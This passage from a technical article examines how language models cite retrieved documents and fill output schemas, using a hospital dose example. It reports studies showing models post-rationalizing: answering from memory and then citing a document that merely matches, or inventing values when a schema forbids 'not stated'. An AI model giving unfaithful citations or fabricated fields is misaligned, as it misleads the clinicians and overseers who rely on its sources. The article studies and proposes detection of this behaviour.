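Alignment can also hide an override. Suppose the model invents the quote "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg", while the guideline has the same sentence with 20 mg. The two sentences share six of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75, above the threshold. The software would replace the invented quote with the real one but leave the claim at 40 mg. An exact search would have rejected the answer. An operator could avoid this by refusing any repair that changes a number.

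The retries make models cite more consistently. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, prompted models gave citations in only 35.6% of cases, and both enforced methods raised this to over 90%. But the F1 score for the yes/no answers fell from 81.8 with prompting to 69.5 with alignment and 63.9 with constrained decoding. Yeginbergen and colleagues dismiss prompting's higher score as a result of missing citations. The missing citations make the score a poor measure of grounding, but the prompted answers were still right more often.

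Models also favored the documents at the start of the prompt. BioASQ questions always came with five documents, and 81.8% of the prompted citations went to the first two, compared with 40% if they had been spread evenly. The share was no lower with alignment (82.3%) or constrained decoding (83.9%). If the hospital's search ranks an old edition of the guideline first and the current one fourth, the model might cite the old one, and that citation would pass every mechanical check.

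These were small models, and larger ones may find passages much more reliably. The study also tested a simpler method that wrote the whole answer first and then searched the documents for matching sentences. It beat all three FullCite methods on ASQA, with 93.74 for documents and 75.07 for passages, and on ExpertQA, with 82.50 and 32.70. On BioASQ it scored only 16.83 for passages.

### Citing during or after generation

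That simpler method is a form of *post-hoc citation*, which attaches sources to a finished answer. In *generation-time citation*, the model writes its answer and citations together. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on four datasets: ALCE (general questions with short documents), LongBench-Cite (general questions with long documents), REASONS (scientific papers) and FEVER (fact-checking). Nearly all the methods used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B.

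The table shows their simple and advanced retrieval systems. *Correctness* is an F1 score for the citations, *coverage* is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response, and time is the average per question. In each pair, the figure for generation-time citation comes first.

| Dataset and system | Coverage (%) | Correctness (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, simple | 34.0 / 62.0 | 31.9 / 34.0 | 6.5 / 9.1 |
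| ALCE, advanced | 37.2 / 74.8 | 20.5 / 42.2 | 17.2 / 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite, simple | 57.7 / 78.0 | 16.7 / 9.3 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced | 65.2 / 78.2 | 12.1 / 11.5 | 17.5 / 9.7 |
| REASONS, simple | 80.2 / 81.4 | 28.2 / 27.2 | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| REASONS, advanced | 97.0 / 98.9 | 27.2 / 25.9 | 9.6 / 6.6 |
| FEVER, simple | 70.2 / 75.4 | 76.9 / 67.1 | 3.0 / 2.8 |
| FEVER, advanced | 27.2 / 74.4 | 93.7 / 76.6 | 3.4 / 2.4 |

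Post-hoc citation had higher coverage in every row, but ALCE was the only benchmark where its citations were more often correct. It was faster in all the advanced systems and slower in three of the four simple ones. The simple systems are the fairer comparison because the advanced ones differ in more than when they cite. For example, one reasons step by step before citing, which takes time. In the simple systems, post-hoc citation had higher coverage but was usually somewhat slower and less often correct.

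The coverage figures are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define coverage almost exactly as they define recall, yet on FEVER the advanced generation-time system scored 88% for recall and 27% for coverage.

Human raters slightly preferred post-hoc citation. They found adequate support for every claim in 78% of its responses, compared with 69% for generation-time citation. But they found citations that were fabricated or from outside the reference set in 37% and 41% of responses respectively, which is far too many for hospital use.

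Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses, but it is weak against overrides because the model has already answered 40 mg when the search for a source begins. The search will return the sentence most similar to the answer, and "The maximum daily dose is 20 mg" is very similar. Citing during generation at least lets the model consult the text before answering, particularly if the schema puts the quote before the claim. Even then, a matching citation doesn't prove that the model used the passage.

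### How Anthropic's citation feature works

An operator can avoid inexact quotes entirely by having the model point to a passage and letting software copy the text. Anthropic's *Citations* feature, which all active Claude models support, works this way:

1. The operator sends the documents and switches citations on for all of them.
2. The system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The operator can instead supply blocks of text, which the system leaves as they are.
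3. The model writes its answer and marks, in an internal format, which sentences support each part.
4. The system turns each mark into a document number, a location and the quoted text. The location is a range of characters for plain text, of pages for a PDF and of blocks for custom content.

In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The claim that the grass is green carries a citation with the first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. The system extracts the quote, so the model can't misquote the document, though it can still choose the wrong sentence. The operator doesn't pay for the quoted text as output tokens.

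Custom blocks would suit a dosing table. The operator could turn each row into a block that includes the drug's name, so a citation to "20 mg" also shows which drug the dose is for. The name has to be in the block because the model can read a document's title but can't cite it. The model also can't cite scanned pages without extractable text.

If an operator requests citations and also enforces a JSON schema, the system returns an error, because citations have to appear between pieces of text and a strict schema leaves no room for them. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* gives the same restriction for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. Asking for JSON only in the prompt avoids the error, but Anthropic warns that the response may then contain few or no citations.

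Anthropic's workaround is to ask the model for one line per field, such as "max_daily_dose: 20 mg", with a citation for each line. The operator's software then builds the structured record from these lines. It must also check that every field has a value and at least one citation, since Anthropic guarantees neither. This check serves the same purpose as the search for uncited claims in the JSON schema.

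The published performance figures come from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic (2025) reported at launch that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most custom systems in internal tests. Endex, which makes AI tools for financial firms, reported that source hallucinations and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero. That result is plausible because extracting quotes by software would eliminate invented ones, but it doesn't measure how often the cited sentences supported the claims.

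### Other providers

In one of OpenAI's two approaches, described in its *Citation Formatting* guide, the developer gives each source an identifier, and the model writes that identifier between special markers. The developer can make whole documents, blocks or ranges of lines citable. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems because line ranges are harder for the model, which is consistent with the gap between documents and passages in FullCite. The guide includes code that extracts the markers and checks that each identifier has a valid form, but the developer has to add a check that the source exists.

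The other approach is OpenAI's hosted search over uploaded files, which returns citations automatically. In OpenAI's example, each citation gives the file's name, its identifier and a position in the answer, but not the supporting passage from the file. A nurse checking a dose would have to search the file for it.

Google's *File search* for the Gemini models can return the retrieved text and, for PDFs, the page number. Google says only that a response "may include" citations. Unlike Anthropic, Google lets developers combine file search with an enforced JSON schema, starting with the Gemini 3 models.

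Cohere lets developers choose when its language models cite documents. By default, according to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the model finishes its answer and then links parts of it to documents. In "fast" mode, it cites as it writes, which Cohere describes as slightly less precise. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a separate service that adds citations to any finished answer. The service returns the supporting passages and a score from 0 to 1 that roughly estimates the share of claims they support. Developers can raise a threshold to get fewer but stronger citations.

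Even when a provider allows citations with enforced JSON, the response may not include them. One developer reported this problem on Google's developer forum, where a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had searched the web but returned empty lists in place of the links between its answer and the sources. Another developer reported the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Structured Output Breaks Annotation*. Both cases involved web search and older models, and the providers may have fixed the problem since. An operator can test for the problem by sending a few questions with known sources and rejecting any response whose citation list is empty.

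## How a required output format affects refusal and accuracy

The citation schema for the dose question let the model leave fields empty, but many schemas don't. A hospital's prescribing software might require only a drug name and a whole number, `max_daily_dose_mg`. If the guideline gives no maximum, the model has no valid way to report that. Even if the prompt includes an instruction to write NOT_IN_GUIDELINE, constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would break the format.

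### A schema without "not stated"

Suppose the guideline gives no maximum dose and the model has reached the dose field. The table shows invented probabilities for the model's next token and treats each dose as one token.

| Next token | No constraint | Number required | Number or null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark that opens "not stated" | 60% | blocked | blocked |
| null | 25% | blocked | 62.5% |
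| 40 | 10% | 66.7% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 33.3% | 12.5% |

Without a schema that requires a number, the model would decline 85% of the time. The requirement prevents it from declining, so 40 mg becomes the most likely answer.

The operator can fix this by changing the field's type from "integer" to "integer or null", or by adding "not_stated" to a field with a fixed list of values. In the example, null then becomes the most likely output, but the model would still give a number 37.5% of the time. The mask divides the probability of "not stated" among all the permitted tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so null gets only part of it. Telling the model in the prompt to write null for a missing dose should reduce the share that goes to numbers.

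### PhantomFill

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how the format affects invention. The inputs were 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, which the input didn't reveal. Only the answer format varied:

- **Free text:** two to four sentences.
- **Escape value:** JSON in which every field accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null.
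- **Required fields:** JSON with a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote, and no escape value.

Software scored the JSON by checking for concrete values, and a language model judged the free text. The table gives the percentage of runs with invented content, sorted by the free-text rate, lowest first. Each figure comes from 40 runs, except the two JSON figures for Opus, which come from 53.

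| Model | Free text | Escape value | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
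| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in all 40 runs with required fields, but in only one of 40 free-text runs and in none of the runs with an escape value.

The nine open-weight models are weaker evidence for Usman's claim that the form itself causes invention. They already invented content in 65% to 100% of free-text runs, which left little room for an increase. Most ignored the escape value, though Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing content in 40% of runs when given one.

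Haiku has a zero in the last column because it broke the format, answering all 40 prompts with prose explaining why it couldn't fill the fields. Opus refused this way in 39 of 53 runs. A program that expects JSON would treat such a reply as an error. If the program retries until the output parses, it may eventually get an invented answer.

In the runs above, the schema appeared only in the prompt. Usman also enforced it on five of the open models. They invented content in 98% to 100% of runs without an escape value and in every run with one. In about 200 runs, no model used the escape value for the sentiment, themes or quote, though two used it a total of 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

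Usman concludes that the models don't use an escape value when it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that they mostly failed to detect that the evidence was missing, since the same five models invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of free-text runs. Usman didn't enforce the schema on the Claude models, so we don't know what Haiku would do if it couldn't reply in prose.

A written ban on inferring sentiment was also unreliable. In an earlier version of the task, the ban cut the rate of invention in free text from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to zero because it wrote null in every field, which an enforced schema that didn't allow null would have prevented. Opus avoided invention with or without the ban. This part of the test had only 10 runs per model.

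The second task used 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment such as "frustrated" for all 20 tickets, but it never invented a quote. The quote field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available". A dose field that accepts only a number can't hold such a note, so it probably carries the same risk as the sentiment list.

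The three Claude models invented nothing in the ticket task, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled every field correctly.

*PhantomFill* has one author and small samples. A rate of 100% in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%. The tasks involve sentiment and customer quotes, not facts in retrieved documents. Because the posts were invented, a model can't have learned the replies to them. It may well have learned a maximum dose for a real drug, and that could make it more likely to fill the field, but the study doesn't test this.

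Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, found that the use of an escape value depends heavily on the model. Li gave four open models 300 restaurant orders and a status field that let them ask for clarification or reject an order as unsafe. With the schema enforced, gpt-oss-120b never accepted an order that it should have stopped, while Gemma 2 2B wrongly accepted 41.7% of all orders, including satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Gemma's rate was 45.0% when the schema was only in the prompt, so enforcement wasn't the cause.

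### Valid JSON with wrong values

An escape value helps only when the answer is missing. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on fields that did have an answer. They gave each model a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the output with a reference. The table gives percentages, with complex schemas weighted more heavily.

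| Source | Records | Best model, correct values | GPT-5.4, valid JSON | GPT-5.4, correct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 83.0 | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| PDF pages converted to text | 209 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 54.6 |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 23.7 | 86.9 | 18.0 |

Some of the errors would be hard to notice. In one meeting the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35", which still fits the schema.

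The scoring probably overstates the problem, because a value had to match the reference exactly. "United States" instead of "American" counted as wrong, as did a correct list in a different order. One sample schema includes a free-text field for reasoning, which would rarely match word for word. GPT-5.4 scored 88.7% on the Wikipedia passages under a softer measure based on shared words.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) scores invented and omitted values separately, which operators could copy. It counts a value as invented if the reference is null, and as omitted if the document has a value but the output lacks the field. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, and a hospital would want to know whether its system invents doses or misses them.

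### Whether enforcement lowers accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. If y* is the correct answer, its probability under the constraint is

P_C(y*) = P(y*) / Z,

where P(y*) is its probability without the constraint. At each token of the correct answer, the model puts some share of its probability on permitted tokens, and Z is the product of those shares. Since Z is at most 1, the division can't lower the probability. In the dose example, allowing a number or null gives Z = 0.40, which is why null rises from 25% to 62.5%.

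The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. If the guideline gives no maximum and the field accepts only numbers, the probability of a correct output is zero. The proof also assumes that the model has already done the same reasoning in both cases. If the format changes the reasoning, accuracy can rise or fall.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same and found that enforcing the format maintained or improved accuracy. The largest gains, of up to 17.4 points, came from ruling out impossible answers. For example, the answer to a puzzle about the last letters of four names had to have exactly four letters. A hospital could restrict doses to a plausible range in the same way, but the model could then never report a true dose limit outside that range.

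Two other studies compared the accuracy lost by asking for a format with the accuracy lost by enforcing it, and got opposite results. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

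*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON output can reduce accuracy much more than asking for it. On 200 school mathematics problems, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Models differed even more in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), where enforcement raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% and cut another's from 92.5% to 35.0%.

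Copying a dose from a page takes much less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, so enforcing an output format may have a smaller effect at the hospital. When Singh and colleagues enforced the format with three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

### Reasoning before the answer

A model writes JSON fields in order, so if the answer field comes first, the model fills it before writing any reasoning in the output. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a study of a car wash puzzle, putting the conclusion first removed the benefit of a structured reasoning prompt.

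More evidence supports letting the model reason in ordinary text and format the result afterwards. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems and asked them to answer in a detailed JSON schema. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed. When Haiku reasoned freely before writing the JSON, it scored 82.0%. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two.

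Putting a reasoning field inside the JSON is simpler than reasoning freely first and formatting the answer as JSON afterward, but it may help less. On Nguyen and colleagues' last-letter task, five of six models did better with free reasoning. However, a larger model did the formatting, which may explain some of the difference.

For the dose question, the natural order is the quote, then the status, then the number. Operators should check that their software keeps this order. *Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) had to name its fields "1_reasoning" and "2_answer" because an older decoding library sorted them alphabetically. That library would have put `max_daily_dose_mg` before `quote`.

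### Enforcement and the decision to decline

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied whether enforcement makes models less willing to decline. Each model received a request and ten software tools, and had to name the right tool or answer "None". Half of the 400 requests had no suitable tool. The prompt stayed the same in three conditions:

1. The model could write up to 256 tokens.
2. It had to stop after one line.
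3. It had to stop after one line and could write only a tool's name or "None".

A grammar also determines where the output ends, so comparing only the first and third conditions would mix two effects. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The first three columns of figures cover requests where the model should decline, and the last covers requests with a suitable tool.

| Model and language | Stopping early | Adding the fixed list | Both | Both, choosing the right tool |
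|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Even with "None" on the list, the models correctly declined less often in five of the six cases, though one of those drops was only half a point. They chose the right tool more often in all six. For the smallest model in Korean, the two effects on declining almost cancel out, so a simple before-and-after test would not have revealed either.

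In 698 cases, adding the list turned a wrong response into a correct "None", but in 545 of those the earlier output had no readable answer. Lee therefore argues that the list makes output readable but doesn't improve the model's judgment.

These models are very small, and choosing a tool differs from reading a guideline. Still, choosing between ten tools and "None" resembles choosing between several doses and null.

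### Design rules

For a guideline that gives no maximum, a safer version of the hospital's output would be:

```json
{
  "drug": "...",
  "quote": null,
  "status": "not_in_documents",
  "max_daily_dose_mg": null
}
```

The evidence supports these rules to different degrees:

- **Give every field that might lack an answer an escape value.** With an enforced schema, this follows from how the mask works. The jump from 0% to 100% for GPT-5.5 rests on one study.
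- **Check that the model uses the escape value.** *PhantomFill* and the restaurant test both found large differences between models. An operator can remove the answer from some of its own documents and count how often the model still fills the field.
- **Don't rely on a written ban to make up for a missing escape value.** This rests on one study with 10 runs per model.
- **Let the model reason before it fills the answer field.** Several studies support this for difficult problems, but none of them tested reading a fact from a retrieved page. The advice to put the reasoning field first within the JSON has less support than the advice to format in a separate step.
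- **Compare results with and without enforcement on the model in use.** The studies disagree too much to predict the effect. The comparison should include questions the model ought to decline, although the evidence that enforcement reduces correct refusals when an escape value is available comes from one study of small models.
- **Treat prose in place of JSON as a possible refusal.** Software should pass it to a person before retrying. The format-breaking refusals come from one study, and nobody has tested whether retries lead to invented answers.

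## Whether a citation shows that the source was used

Quote matching and the other mechanical checks can show that a cited passage exists, and a careful reader can confirm that it supports the claim, but neither shows where the model got the claim. A citation is *faithful* only if the model used the cited passage to produce the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for faithfulness: the document was in the context, it supports the claim, and it causally affected the claim. They call the second condition "citation correctness", although a claim that meets it can still be false if the document is wrong.

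### A remembered dose with a matching page

Suppose page 3 of the hospital's guideline gives a maximum daily dose of 20 mg, and two models also learned that figure in training. One model copies the number from the page. The other recalls it, then looks for a sentence that agrees and cites page 3. Both write "The maximum daily dose is 20 mg (page 3)", which is grounded and correct.

Then the hospital lowers the limit to 15 mg. The first model answers 15 mg, but the second still answers 20 mg and may still cite page 3, since that page names the drug and its daily maximum.

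The second model gets its answer from memory and then finds a document to cite for it, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*.

### Planting words in another document

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The model answered a question from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages, and marked which passages supported each phrase.
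2. The researchers took a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, and added it to the end of a different document. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. If the phrase appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model cited the altered document for it.

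The question in the example was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model cited the Nixon passage, which doesn't answer the question even with the actor's name added to the end. The table gives the counts from the longer published version, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*.

| Altered document | Tests | Phrase appeared again | Altered document cited | Share of matched cases |
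|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for another phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The study's headline figure of "up to 57%" unfaithful citations comes from the 273 of 476 in the middle row. This is how often the model cited the document containing a planted phrase, counting only answers that repeated the phrase. Across all 702 tests of that kind, the share is 39%. Neither number measures how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Command R+ cites an average of about three documents per phrase, so it often cites the altered document alongside genuine sources rather than in place of them. In the *Rocky* example, the model still cited both original passages.

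Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with stricter rules on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They planted four words in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited. Each sentence had to carry exactly one citation, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping another. They counted every test, including those where the planted words didn't reappear. The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about web text.

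They also checked how often the model would have cited each passage with nothing planted in it. This starting rate was 0% for passages that the model had ignored and 100% for passages that it had already cited elsewhere in the answer. For the second group, counting citations anywhere in the new answer gave rates of 79% to 90%, which were meaningless because the model had cited all of those passages before anything was planted. Wallat and colleagues checked the citation for the particular phrase, so this problem doesn't by itself undermine their 55%.

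In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The Ledger article was still in the prompt, though, and the model may well have taken the name from it both times. So the planting test shows that citations can follow wording, but not that the answer came from training. Khan and Bhuyan also point out a more charitable reading, in which a model told to answer from the passages could be said to obey by citing the cartoon, since its summary now contains the words.

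Training a model to give correct answers didn't help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers without regard to citations. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original model, and the third was slightly worse. However, the agents had been trained to run their own searches, and in this test they had to use five fixed passages.

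### Matching names inside one model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that determine whether it cites. They gave the model each short question twice, once with a sentence that answers it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the model answered, the researchers compared its score for an opening bracket, which would start a citation, with its score for a full stop.

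They then used *activation patching*, which copies an internal vector from one run into the other and measures how far the model's preference shifts:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant).

Each term is the bracket's lead over the full stop. Suppose the bracket leads by 4 with the relevant document and trails by 2 with the irrelevant one. If copying a vector from the relevant-document run into the irrelevant-document run gives the bracket a lead of 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means the vector restores half of the preference for citing.

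One of the most influential vectors was the one for the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but the vector differs because only one of the preceding documents mentions Uganda. Patching this vector was enough to restore or break the citation. The vector for the answer was not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on whether a name in the question also appears in the document, which would help explain why a few planted words can attract a citation.

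No single part of the model controls citing. Disrupting one attention head could remove more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring one head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. The researchers therefore adjusted many parts at once. Multiplying the outputs of the parts that favor citing by 1.2 produced over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying the outputs of another set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations.

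These adjustments change how readily the model cites a document, but they don't make the model use it. An added citation therefore may not show that the model used the document. Across the full set of questions, turning the parts up increased both proper and spurious citations. On 6,808 harder questions that need several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

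The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one-sentence documents, and 13 spurious citations is a tiny sample. The irrelevant sentences were also about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that doesn't name its capital. For the hospital, that would be a page about the right drug that doesn't give a maximum dose, and a model that matches names could easily cite it for a 40 mg maximum it remembered. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so their suggestion that citing runs in parallel with answering is still a hypothesis.

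### Changing the value in the document

The 15 mg example suggests a more direct test, changing the document and asking again. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with questions whose answers contained a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced the number throughout the passages with a false one. A model that then gave the false number had used the text, and one that gave the original number had answered from training.

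On one set of Wikipedia questions, the share of answers that came from training rather than the retrieved text rose from 1.2% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest of the six models, 89% to 100% of the answers from training included a citation, about the same as for answers from the text. The citations for answers from training could not be right, because the passages no longer contained the old number.

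Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date more often when the false date was further from it: in 4.6% of cases at a distance of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. *ClashEval* found the same pattern with altered doses. A hospital could run this test on a copy of its own guideline. Changing 20 mg to 15 mg would be a better test than changing it to 200 mg, which a model might reject as a misprint.

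The test should also change the number everywhere it appears, including in titles. Abbas and colleagues first edited only the text of each passage, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. Models could then read the original date from the title, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the document's altered number, added the one it had learned in training, and flagged that the source appeared wrong. Abbas and colleagues count this as using the text, which seems right. It would also be the most useful answer for a nurse.

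The test covers only numbers, and the researchers discarded the 19% to 24% of cases where the answer gave neither value. The test could also count a faithful citation as unfaithful, because a model might use the original passage but reject the altered version when it looks wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also ran a verifier model, which checks whether a passage supports a claim, and it separated remembered answers from the rest no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This explanation fits unaltered documents, but here the passages contradicted the remembered numbers, so a better verifier should have caught many of the remembered answers.

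### Removing the cited passage

Another causal test keeps the answer fixed and removes the passage. If *s* is the sentence, *q* the question, *C* the context and *d* the cited passage, the effect of the passage is

log P(s | q, C) − log P(s | q, C without d).

To test whether a sentence depended on a passage, software can have the model score the finished sentence with the passage in the prompt and again without it, adding up the log probabilities of the sentence's tokens each time. This doesn't require the model to generate new text. If the total is much higher with the passage, the sentence depended on it. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) recommends keeping the other documents' numbers unchanged when one document is removed. Otherwise, a citation such as "[4]" may become less likely merely because document 4 is now document 3.

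The table uses invented probabilities for the dose alone and natural logarithms.

| Case | With page 3 | Without page 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "20", model has no firm prior | 90% | 5% | 2.89 |
| Answer "20", model already knows it | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Answer "20", page 7 repeats it | 95% | 93% | 0.02 |
| Answer "40", page 3 gives 20 mg | 55% | 80% | −0.37 |

The test works well in the first and last rows. Removing the page makes 20 mg much less likely in the first row and the overriding 40 mg more likely in the last.

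In the second row, the model could have produced 20 mg with or without page 3, so the difference is close to zero even if it copied the number from that page. Abbas and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the altered text for 191 of the 220 claims where it could produce the number without any passages. A model that knows a fact evidently doesn't always answer from memory.

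The third row fails because page 7 gives the same dose as page 3, so removing page 3 alone has little effect. Removing both pages might reduce the probability to 5%. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this in long visual documents, using a selected set of questions whose answers appeared in more than one place. In 41% to 56% of cases, masking one region made it look unnecessary, although masking every copy changed the answer. A dosing guideline that repeats its limits in a summary table would cause the same mistake. Removing all the passages that state the dose would prevent the mistake, but the result would no longer show which passage the model used.

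The test also loses information when it averages over a whole sentence. The model's predictions for the words "The maximum daily dose is" would hardly change, so a difference of 2.89 on the number becomes about 0.36 per token in a sentence of eight tokens. Abbas and colleagues compared several such tests using the *AUC*, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen remembered claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one taken from the text. Random guessing scores 0.5. Removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67, while comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the whole context averaged 0.79. Even the better method was too inaccurate to act on, because remembered claims were so rare that fewer than half of the flags were right.

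*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends the removal test to label each part of the context as a real source or as something the model already knew. It ignores negative differences, divides each remaining difference by their total to get its share, and labels a part as a source if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of parts. With three parts and differences of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first part has 80% of the total and counts as a source. But differences of 0.04, 0.005 and 0.005 give the same shares, so the rule would still label the first part as a source even though removing it made almost no difference.

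### Context sensitivity as a detector

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, used a version of this test to find sentences that the retrieved text doesn't support. The basic detector scores each sentence with all of the retrieved text and with none of it, then flags sentences whose probability hardly changes. Removing all of the text avoids the problem of repeated passages, but not the problem of known facts. The scoring model can differ from the one that wrote the answer, so an operator can check answers from a commercial model whose token probabilities are unavailable.

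The table gives the AUC for telling unsupported sentences from supported ones. AlignScore and MiniCheck are verifiers trained for this purpose, and the judge is a general 14-billion-parameter model prompted to assess each sentence.

| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without context | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| The same, plus other features and a small classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
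| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model, the basic detector reached 0.717 on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. MiniCheck was far more accurate and needed less than twice as much computation as that detector, so the method mainly suits an operator who can't run a trained verifier.

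The detector did worst on short factual answers, which a model can often produce from memory, and a dose is that kind of answer. It may be more useful for summaries of a patient's record, which a model could not write from memory.

Bouke's detector can also identify a likely source for a sentence by removing one chunk of text at a time and picking the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's score most. For 120 supported sentences, three annotators judged that this chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. These results don't measure whether the model that wrote the answer used the chunk, because the study's labels record whether the text supports a sentence, and the scoring model hadn't written any of the answers.

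### Letting a model cite its own knowledge

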